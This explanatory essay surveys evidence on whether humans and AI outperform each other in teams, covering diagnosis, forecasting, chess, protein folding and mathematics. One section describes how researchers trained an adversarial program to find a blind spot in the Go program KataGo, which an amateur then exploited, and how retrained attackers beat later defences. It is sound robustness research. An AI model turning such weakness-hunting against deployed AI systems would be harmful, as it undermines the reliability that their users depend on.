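| 1 | 33% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Both are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives eight patients a 75 per cent chance of being ill, and six of them are. The doctor gives another three patients a one in three chance, and one of them is ill. Alone, each classifies 17 of the 20 patients correctly. Following whoever is more confident gets only 16 right, and so does averaging their probabilities.

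Both rules fail on the four patients for whom either the doctor or the AI puts the chance of illness at 75 per cent and the other puts it at 33. Because 75 is further from 50 than 33 is, both rules conclude that these patients are ill, but none of them is. The doctor's 75 per cent is accurate for her eight patients as a group but badly wrong for the two on whom the AI disagrees, and she can't tell this from her own calibration.

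The theorem has one exception, for a predictor that is completely certain. If a calibrated predictor gives a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, it is always right, even when the other predictor disagrees. One party can therefore make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious errors. If the doctor decides and the AI overrules her only when it is certain, they get 18 of the 20 patients right, one more than either alone. In a hospital, the second party might be software that blocks only impossible doses. A probability of 95 per cent would not be enough for the guarantee, because the predictor may be wrong in exactly the cases where the two disagree. Real people and programs are also sometimes wrong when they claim to be certain, so in practice the safety of this arrangement depends on how often that happens.

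With records of past patients, the team in the table could learn that patients with one probability of 75 per cent and another of 33 have always been healthy, and then classify all 20 correctly. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful combinations rely either on independent errors, as in Condorcet's theorem, or on learning how the members' predictions relate to one another and to the outcomes. They recommend learning, because nobody can generally guarantee that a person and an AI err independently. In "learning to defer", for instance, developers train a system on past cases to decide whether the person or the AI should handle a new one.

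The theorem also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. If the probabilities are scored by squared error instead, averaging them never does worse than the worst member, which follows from the identity for averages. In the table, averaging reduces the mean squared error from 0.108 for either predictor to 0.079, although it gets fewer yes-or-no answers right. So it matters whether a team has to produce a probability or a decision.

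The proof shows that every such rule does badly in some situation, but not how common those situations are. A rule that fails only in rare, contrived cases might work well in practice. The theorem is more useful as a warning against assuming that two good predictors and a sensible rule must make a good team. Experiments often find no synergy, and poor human judgement may not be the only reason.

### Can diversity beat ability?

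Averages, votes and the rules above combine finished answers, but team members can also take over one another's unfinished work. A well-known claim about the value of diversity is about teams that work this way. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers did better than a team of the best individual performers. They argued that the best performers in a large pool tend to be similar, so they have little to offer one another.

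In Romaniega's small example of how it works, there are four possible answers, and each solver either improves an answer or leaves it alone.

| Current answer | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, and solvers 2 and 3 each reach 0.69. Together the three always reach d. Starting from a, for example, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves from b to c, and solver 1 then moves to d. Two copies of solver 1 reach only 0.75 because both get stuck at b. Solvers 2 and 3 together reach 0.81, so Romaniega is wrong, by average value, to write that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform it in this example.

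Hong and Page's main evidence was a computer simulation, which *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated. The simulation places 2,000 possible answers in a ring and gives each a random value from 1 to 100. A solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12, such as 12, 4 and 5. It tries them in turn and moves whenever a step leads to a higher value. When it gets stuck, the next solver continues from there, until nobody can improve the answer. In the 2019 paper, teams of nine random solvers averaged 94.82, and teams of the nine best individuals averaged 92.53. The random team did better on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 such rings. On one ring, all nine of the best solvers used steps of both 4 and 12, so they soon ran out of new places to look.

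Hong and Page also published a theorem to explain the result. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that it was false as stated, because it failed when two answers had the same value. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but she considered the corrected version trivial. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, that for every answer except the best, some solver can improve it, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. It follows almost immediately that all the solvers together beat any number of copies of the best one.

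The random group in the theorem is also so large that it almost certainly contains every kind of solver. For example, Thompson compared fifty solvers drawn at random from six types with the best fifty out of 10,000 draws, which are almost certainly all copies of the same solver. Page had applied the theorem to hiring 200 employees from a pool of thousands, but job applicants are not identical copies of one another. People with the same skills can also divide the work, whereas ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times.

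Thompson also reproduced the simulation's result, but attributed it to randomness. When she chose teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random team. However, that measure compares step sizes position by position, so it rates the steps 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though solvers using them can make the same moves. A team can therefore get the highest diversity score while its members use many of the same steps.

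Several philosophers and social scientists defended Hong and Page. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but valued her point about randomisation. Daniel Singer argued in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain the result, and that the dispute shows we need a better measure of diversity. Grim and colleagues also report that some deliberately diverse teams regularly beat random ones. These replies answer the objection about randomness fairly well, but they do not make the theorem any more applicable to hiring.

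Grim and colleagues raised a different objection, which limits the claim more. On a completely random landscape, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are only the ones whose steps happened to suit that landscape. Real experts do well on many similar problems. When the researchers made neighbouring answers similar in value, ability carried over from one landscape to another, and teams of experts typically beat more diverse ones. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't give reliable evidence of when it does.

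This idea matters for a person working with a machine because a weaker partner can help a stronger one past the points where it gets stuck. A second copy of the same program may not be able to do this. But the solvers in these models always recognise a better answer and never replace it with a worse one. The benefit is therefore most likely where the partners can check each step, as with the code-breaking groups, for example by testing a program after every change.

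## What do experiments with human-AI teams show?

In most experiments, people did better with AI than without it, but not as well as the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The clearest exception comes from medical diagnosis, where researchers combined answers that doctors and language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) had given separately.

### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues have pooled the results of these experiments twice. Their 2024 synthesis, mostly about older AI such as image classifiers, contains 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. Their second, automated synthesis, from October 2026, covers only generative AI and contains 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

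The experiments measured performance in many ways, including accuracy, speed and the quality of writing. To put the results on one scale, both syntheses use Hedges' g:

g = (team's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation

The calculation of g also includes a slight correction for small samples. The standard deviation shows how widely individual results vary. If it is 10 marks in an exam, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 marks.

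On this scale, the 2026 synthesis found that people working with AI scored on average 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people or AI. The 2024 synthesis found the same pattern, with averages of 0.64 above and 0.23 below. If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. The two syntheses share almost no experiments, so a few odd studies are unlikely to have produced the pattern.

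The evidence on synergy is much thinner than the evidence on augmentation, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The −0.35 comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments. Comparing teams with the higher of two measured averages is also slightly biased against the teams, because chance tends to inflate the higher average. If people and AI are equally good and each measured average has a typical random error of 0.15 standard deviations, the higher one will be about 0.08 too high, which is far too little to explain a loss of 0.35.

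In the 2024 synthesis, team performance depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Teams beat people by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In the 2026 synthesis, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. These findings are compatible because a strong AI helps the people who use it but also gives the team a higher score to beat, so augmentation can rise while synergy falls.

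In the 2024 analysis, results also depended on the type of task. Teams lost 0.27 when they made decisions and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. However, only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating anything, and the gain could be due to chance.

In 2026, teams showed more augmentation and synergy when people and AI did different parts of the job. For example, an analyst might choose the questions and check the figures while the AI writes the summary. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, though explanations had made no clear difference in 2024. Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, gained less than other participants.

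Vaccaro and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory. They examined many features without correcting for the number of tests, and some features tend to occur together. For instance, if experts divide the work with AI more often than students do, an apparent benefit of dividing the work may come from expertise.

Results also varied so widely between experiments that the average of −0.35 cannot be used to predict how a particular team will do. In the 2026 results, differences in tasks, participants and AI systems accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in augmentation and 94 per cent of the variation in synergy, and chance accounted for the rest. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, put the share for the 2024 synthesis at 97.7 per cent and warn that the findings of that synthesis may not describe work with current systems.

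Small experiments reported larger gains over people alone than big ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Leaving out the outliers reduced the average gain to 0.45 and the average loss to 0.20.

For the 2026 synthesis, AI agents found the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company agreed with 90 per cent of a sample of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions made after a full reading. It found no wrong figures in 30 papers. These checks make gross errors unlikely, but they were small and no outside researcher took part.

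### Pooling the answers of doctors and models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared groups that mixed doctors and language models with groups of only doctors or only models in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had made of 2,133 written cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals. They also gave the cases to five models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B. Doctors could name one diagnosis or rank several, and each model ranked five.

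Software first used a standard medical vocabulary to match different names for the same disease. Each time a doctor or model listed a diagnosis, the software gave it 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for that doctor or model. It then ranked the group's diagnoses by their total points.

Suppose two doctors and a model, each with a weight of 1, diagnose a woman who has a cough, a fever and chest pain and has recently been near a building site. One doctor ranks bronchitis first, the other asthma, and the model pneumonia. All three rank histoplasmosis, a fungal lung infection, second. Histoplasmosis gets 1.5 points and the others get 1 each, so it becomes the group's first choice even though no member ranked it first.

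The researchers used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and tested them on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all the doctors shared one, because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases. Mixed groups usually did less well with equal weights, but they still generally beat individual doctors and models.

*Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the accuracy of each model. The table combines these figures with the published figures for doctors.

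| Who made the diagnosis | Right diagnosis in the top five |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, the least accurate model | 45% |
| One doctor, on average | 51% |
| Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate model | 65% |
| All five models together | 72% |
| Five doctors together | 78% |

Five doctors together did better than five models, even though four of the models were better than the average doctor. The measure is a little unfair to individual doctors, because a model had five chances to be right and a doctor who named a single diagnosis had only one.

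Groups that mixed doctors and models did even better. Adding one doctor improved every model's results, and adding a model improved the doctors' results in nearly all comparisons. A group of doctors also gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another doctor. Mixed groups also did best when only the first diagnosis counted, so longer lists of diagnoses don't fully explain their advantage.

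The published figures can be used to estimate how much a mixed group could gain. The right diagnosis was on one doctor's list, the best model's list or both in about 76 per cent of cases. With a joint list from five doctors instead of one doctor's list, this rose to about 85 per cent. A list that pools the doctors' and the model's answers may do worse if it ranks the right diagnosis too low.

Groups that combined doctors and models did better because doctors and models made different mistakes. When a model left out the right diagnosis, a single doctor still named it in 30 to 38 per cent of cases, and usually listed it first. The models agreed with one another more than with the doctors, especially when the models were wrong.

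The study included no patients. The platform's editors may also have chosen cases for their teaching value, which would leave out many of the simple complaints that doctors see every day. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The groups also existed only in software, so no doctor had to read a model's answer and decide whether to believe it.

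### Advice or a separate opinion

A doctor who asks an AI for advice has to judge, case by case, whether the AI is right. Pooling their answers avoids this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much accuracy people lose by having to make that judgement, using ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on questions such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous, a video is fake or an offender will be arrested again.

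Researchers compared AI advice with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without AI advice, decides between the two answers. The researchers simulated the procedure using judgements that people had already made without AI.

The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall difference was 4.45 points.

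The person and the AI disagreed at first in about a third of cases. When the AI was right in these cases, people who saw its advice switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time, while the second person in the tree chose its answer 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, while the second person in the tree chose correctly only 47 per cent of the time. The tree still did better overall because disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21 per cent of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up only 13 per cent.

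These averages also allow a rough comparison with the AI alone, which was right in 77 per cent of cases.

| Method | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 69% |
| One person with AI advice | 74% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 77% |
| AI alone | 77% |

On average, the tree recovers the accuracy people lose by handling advice badly, but it is almost no more accurate than the AI alone. There was some synergy in a few datasets, where even advised people were more accurate than the AI, and the tree was more accurate still.

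The tree also needs a second person in 20 to 49 per cent of cases. Part of its advantage over advice may come from that person's extra work, because people who received advice had no colleague to consult. An organisation could keep the cost down by using its best experts only for disagreements. For the least accurate third of participants, a tree was 17 points better than AI advice when the second person was highly accurate, but 1 point worse when the second person was inaccurate.

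Having the AI explain its advice did not generally close the gap. The tree beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and did worse in three. All three came from an experiment on fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51 per cent of the time in that experiment and the AI 87 per cent, so a person should not have been settling disagreements with the AI.

In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, a score for errors that participants had in common fell from 47.1 without AI to 25.7 when they had its help during the diagnosis. Consulting the same AI could instead have led them all to make the same mistakes, which would have made a second opinion less useful. Without AI, a majority vote raised accuracy from 67.8 to 70.5 per cent, although it would have reached 75.6 per cent if the errors had been independent. Participants with AI were individually more accurate and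 gained more from voting, probably because the AI corrected many of the mistakes that people tend to share.

### Doctors with a chatbot

In a randomised trial published by Ethan Goh and colleagues in 2024, doctors gained very little from a language model that performed much better than they did. Fifty doctors had an hour to work on up to six written cases, either with ordinary resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and took 519 seconds per case, while the others scored 74 per cent and took 565 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

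The doctors had no training in using the model, whereas the researchers wrote careful instructions for it when they tested it alone. So some of the gap may come from the questions the doctors asked rather than from their reluctance to believe the answers.

A more structured way of working produced better results. In a trial with 70 participants, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), clinicians and an AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and differed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82. Both did clearly better than clinicians using ordinary resources, who scored 75. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from either way of working together, so there was no sign that adding a clinician improved on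 the AI.

AI may help doctors most with diseases they have never seen. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI improved doctors' accuracy most on conditions that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, where they had been least accurate alone. But doctors sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one the AI suggested.

### Two experiments on working teams

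*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) studied a more open-ended task than diagnosing a written case, which takes a few minutes and has a right answer. In a one-day online workshop, 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for real product problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

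Expert judges rated solutions from pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher than solutions from individuals without AI. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher than the same baseline, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. Adding a second person therefore raised the score by only 0.02 when people had AI. Individuals with AI also spent about 16 per cent less time on the task than individuals without it.

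Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both proposed more balanced solutions, so the AI seems to have provided some of the knowledge a colleague from the other department would have brought. About 15 per cent of pairs with AI produced a solution in the top tenth, against about 6 per cent of individuals without it. A company looking for one excellent idea might therefore still want pairs, even if their average solution is hardly better.

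For *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly paired people with either another person or an AI agent. The 2,310 participants made 11,138 advertisements in a shared online workspace, where the agent could send messages, edit text and create images. People paired with an agent produced 60 per cent more per person than people paired with each other. This measure favours the agent because it doesn't count the agent as a worker. At that rate, a person and an agent together make eight advertisements in the time two people together make ten.

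The pairs with an AI agent wrote better text, and the pairs of people chose better images. The researchers then published a selection of the advertisements, which were shown about 5 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of pair did about equally well overall. A person working with an agent may still be a good bargain despite somewhat lower output, because the employer saves the cost of a second employee.

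Both experiments compared people with AI to people without it, so they measured augmentation rather than synergy. They were also too short to show what happens once a team gets used to its software or starts to rely on it.

### Forecasting

Forecasting suits human-machine teams because forecasters give probabilities, which are easy to average. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues tested SAGE, a system that combined human and machine forecasts according to their estimated skill. Over eight months, 1,085 people answered 398 questions about world events, and some of them saw forecasts from statistical models. SAGE was more accurate than a comparison group that had no machine forecasts.

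Language models can also help people who forecast individually. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people an assistant. One version followed the methods of superforecasters, and another was deliberately overconfident and ignored how often similar events had happened before. People using either version were roughly a quarter more accurate than people given a weaker model that offered no forecasts. Oddly, the overconfident version helped nearly as much as the superforecasting one. The superforecasting version had a clearer lead once the researchers left out one unusual question, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the choice of questions.

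*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by Schoenegger and colleagues, compared the forecasts of 12 language models with those of 925 people on 31 questions. The models' median forecast was about as accurate as the people's. Two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, then revised their forecasts after being shown the people's median. Their forecasts became 17 to 28 per cent more accurate, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was better still, so the models too made worse use of advice than a simple rule would have.

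Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of forecasts by people and models. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent gets 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, and the best models had already overtaken the general public. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Experiments with models from 2023 and 2024 are therefore weak evidence about whether a good forecaster can still improve on the best model.

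### Which designs worked?

| Design | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of people and AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled diagnoses (Zöller and colleagues) | Better | Better |
| Second person settles disagreements (Berger and colleagues) | Better | About equal on average |
| Separate opinions, then a summary (Everett and colleagues) | Better | No significant difference |
| Doctors free to use a chatbot (Goh and colleagues) | No significant difference | Worse |
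| Product ideas at Procter & Gamble | Better | Not compared |

The designs in which people and AI first answered separately did better than the one that let doctors use a chatbot as they liked. Pooling their answers worked best, probably partly because the software had records of how accurate the doctors and models had been. The doctors in Goh's trial had to judge how far to trust an unfamiliar system from its answers alone.

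However, collecting separate answers did not produce synergy everywhere, perhaps because the tasks differed in how many answers were possible. On a yes-or-no question, a person and an AI who are both wrong necessarily agree, so the confirmation tree accepts their mistake without input from anyone else. A diagnosis can be wrong in thousands of ways, so two members who both miss the right disease will often name different ones, and a correct answer that several members share can outrank theirs. If this explanation is right, pooling should help most with open-ended questions that have a definite answer.

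Newer models are probably more accurate than those tested in several of these experiments. The models in the diagnosis study date from 2023 and 2024, and the best of them diagnosed 65 per cent of cases correctly. Margondai and colleagues describe a later Microsoft study in which a system of several models solved 80 to 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. The doctors were generalists who could not use search engines or ask colleagues, so the true gap is smaller. But as models become more accurate, there are fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct, so adding one doctor might no longer improve the best models of 2026.

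The failure to achieve synergy on average has been more persistent, appearing with both older AI and generative AI. Better models don't necessarily remove it, because they also raise the score that a team has to beat. How people handle advice may also change more slowly than the models do. If people keep rejecting two-thirds of the correct answers that contradict their own, they will reject more correct answers as AI becomes more accurate.

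## Do people still add anything once the machine is stronger?

In chess, people with ordinary computers could still beat the strongest machine in 2005, but by 2017 the machines were probably ahead. Nobody has since shown that a person improves the best engine. In science and mathematics, people have kept a role for longer. They choose problems, handle the few cases that software cannot settle, and judge what a result is worth.

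### The chess story of 2005

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played a match of "advanced chess", in which both players consult a computer during the game. He drew 3–3 with the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games prove little, but a program that warns both players of blunders gives more help to the player who makes more of them.

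In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had the help of computers and a strong colleague, by 2.5 to 1.5. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of the grandmasters had ratings about 1,000 points above theirs. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below their opponents should score about 0.3 per cent of the points against them without a computer.

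Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked two or three candidate moves, from experience or because their programs agreed on them. Each man analysed different moves, and then they compared the promising ones in two programs, Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each program judged particular kinds of position and how to get round the "horizon effect", in which a program can miss a threat that lies just beyond the limited number of moves it calculates ahead.

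The amateurs did much of their work before the games. In the decisive game, they chose an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of online games, then a move he had found in a recent correspondence game. Dobrov was soon spending minutes on each move while the amateurs were still following their preparation. Later they rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked highest, because they thought another would force Dobrov to misplace his queen.

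The tournament is good evidence that playing chess well and using chess programs well are different skills. Cramton and Stephen were weak players but experts at preparing openings and querying engines, so "weak human" describes them badly. The result is weaker evidence that their process was better than everyone else's, because a team facing an equally good opponent has a 36 per cent chance of scoring at least 2.5 points out of four if half the games are drawn.

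The final also doesn't show whether people improve on a machine alone, because both sides were hybrid teams. Kasparov based that comparison on the poor result of Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Hydra was certainly stronger than unaided people. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* reported that in the same month it beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, by 5.5 to 0.5. But in the freestyle tournament, Hydra lost points through errors by its operators and its program. One version played without human intervention and scored 3.5 out of 8, while another played with it and scored 4, so human help added half a point at most.

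A slower match tested this more directly. Arno Nickel, a German correspondence player who could consult other programs, won two games against an older version of Hydra and drew a third against a newer version in December 2005. Given months per game, a person with ordinary engines could still find things that the strongest machine missed.

### Chess since then

That advantage did not last. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) says that "centaurs", the chess world's name for human-machine teams, consistently finished first in the eight freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. But the chess computer Hydra won the second of them, in April 2006, by a full point, though it only tied for fifth in June. In 2009 the Italian player Eros Riccio, playing as a centaur, beat a program running on 55 computers. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, however, an engine came first and the best centaur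 came third. Kasparov still said that year that a centaur with a suitable operator could beat the top machines.

More recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and think about a move for days. Almost every game at the top level is now a draw.

| World championship final | Games counted | Won by ordinary play | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd (2020–22) | 120 | 1 | Forfeits and a clerical error |
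| 33rd (2022–25) | 126 | 0 | 10 wins after an opponent died |
| 34th (since December 2024) | About 57 | 0 | Unfinished games |

*Lengthy Correspondence* (The Spectator Australia, 2022) reports that the 32nd champion, Jon Edwards, spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and failed. His two wins came from an opponent's apparent slip in entering a move and from a player who forfeited nearly all his games. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records that ten players share the 33rd title. Each drew every game except the one against the former champion A. S. Dronov, who died during the event. Tani's 2026 report of the same name counts 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final as finished, all of them drawn.

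If good human judgement had let the better players win even 5 per cent of these 303 or so games, there would have been about 15 ordinary wins instead of one. But the draws do not prove that people add nothing, because all the finalists have strong engines and chess is probably a draw when neither side makes a mistake. In that case, a player who improved on the engine's moves would get the same half point as one who copied them.

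A better test would pit a person working with an engine against the same engine alone. The games could start from the unbalanced positions that organisers of engine tournaments already use to avoid constant draws. Researchers have done little work of this kind. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found human-AI collaboration among the less explored subjects.

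Shoresh and Loewenstein tested for synergy between two chess programs instead of between a person and a program. Maia imitates a strong amateur, and Leela learned chess only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The table gives results from 1,000 games against a third program, for a Maia and a Leela of nearly equal strength. A draw counts as half a win.

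| Who played, or who chose between the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| A strong engine that evaluated both moves | 48–50% |
| A manager trained on the results of earlier team games | 54% |
| A manager that could simulate how the opponent would reply | 80% |

The trained manager started with no chess knowledge and never saw the two suggested moves. It learned which partner to rely on in which positions, and this helped more than the strong engine's expertise. The strong engine chose as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela had to play it. But anyone who owned that engine could have done even better by letting it play alone, since it would have scored 94 per cent at its strongest setting.

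The first two kinds of manager still produced a team that beat Leela alone when Leela was somewhat stronger, but not when it was much stronger. Only the last manager continued to find positions where Maia's move was better, and no real player could have such a manager because it had access to the opponent's program. A much weaker partner may therefore still be right occasionally, but the team can benefit only if somebody can tell when.

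### A blind spot in Go

In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional. He had no computer help during the games. Researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR AI had earlier trained another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. This revealed that KataGo misjudged the safety of large groups of stones in certain unusual positions, and Pelrine learned to create such positions himself.

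The attacking program beat KataGo in nearly all their games without Pelrine's help, though it played ordinary Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. People had the idea of looking for a weakness in a program that seemed unbeatable, and Pelrine could recognize a danger that KataGo missed. Someone who knew about the weakness might therefore be useful as KataGo's partner, but the games did not test this because Pelrine played against KataGo.

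KataGo's developers responded by training it on such positions. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Some worked against the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. So an engine can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes an amateur would notice, even after its developers have tried to remove them.

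### From Foldit to AlphaFold

Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes. In the computer game Foldit, players bend and twist such a chain on the screen and score points for shapes that the software rates as stable. In 2011 Firas Khatib and colleagues reported that players had taken about three weeks to find a good model of a protease, an enzyme that a monkey retrovirus needs to multiply. Scientists had tried to determine its structure for more than ten years.

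The scientists had X-ray measurements from a crystal of the enzyme, but they needed a roughly correct model to interpret them, and automated methods had not produced one. Players took over one another's half-finished models, much like the solvers in Hong and Page's simulation. They were also willing to make the score worse for a while to reach a better shape, where software often got stuck. The scientists then checked the players' model against the X-ray data and found that it was good enough.

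In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 began to predict many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods. The players' advantage on this kind of problem had lasted about nine years. AlphaFold's database now covers more than 200 million proteins (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*), far more than players could work through.

People were still involved, but earlier. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades. King points out that people generally choose the problem for such a predictive model, select its training data and decide how to measure success.

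King's robot scientist, Adam, took over more of the process in a narrow field. It formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised them based on the results. But King thinks human scientists are still better at flexible thinking, in their unwritten practical understanding of experiments, and at telling important questions from merely manageable ones. This is one expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but he has spent much of his career automating science and has little reason to overstate what human scientists can do.

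### Twenty-two million questions in algebra

In September 2024 Terence Tao proposed a project that was much too large for one person and mostly too tedious for a group. It was about simple laws for an operation that combines two things into one, as addition does. Examples are the commutative law (the order doesn't matter) and the associative law (the placement of brackets doesn't matter). Tao listed the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked which of them imply which others, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

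One law does not imply another if some operation obeys the first and breaks the second. Averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. Averaging 0 and 0, then averaging the result with 4, gives 2. Averaging 0 and 4 first, then averaging 0 with the result, gives 1. So the commutative law does not imply the associative law.

More than 50 people contributed to the Equational Theories Project. Simple programs disproved most of the false implications by testing huge numbers of small operations. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed rules, proved many of the true ones. Others followed from implications already proved, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Large language models played only a small part, mainly in writing code.

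Within about three weeks, fewer than 1,000 of the 22 million implications remained open. Settling those took most of the following six months. Volunteers had to invent new ways of constructing operations, often infinite ones that no program could find by trying small cases. They completed the last proofs in April 2025. Of the implications, 8,178,279 are true, including the 4,694 in which a law implies itself, and 13,855,357 are false.

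Tao's project could accept help from strangers because it used Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. In the Polymath project of 2009, other mathematicians had to read each contribution and decide whether it was right. Lean did this in Tao's project, so a proof from an unknown amateur or an unreliable program was as safe to use as one from Tao. People could then spend their time organising the work and working on the few cases that needed a new idea. Those cases were less than 0.01 per cent of the total, but the project could not be finished until they were solved.

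### Mathematics in 2026

Language models improved quickly after that, and by 2026 some systems were producing new proofs with little or no human help. It is often hard to tell from the announcements how much help they had.

In January, Tao described the solution of problem 728, one of Paul Erdős's open problems, as more or less autonomous. The proof came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean. However, people had chosen the problem, commented on a first attempt and worked out what Erdős had probably meant by his unclear wording.

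In February a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet made public. Google DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia had solved six without human help, based on the majority view of the experts the company consulted, who disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI also tried the questions. Its researchers gave their model no ideas for proofs, but they asked it to expand some arguments after experts had commented, and for some questions they picked the best of several attempts. The model produced the mathematics in both cases, but OpenAI's entry also depended on people who could recognise a good proof.

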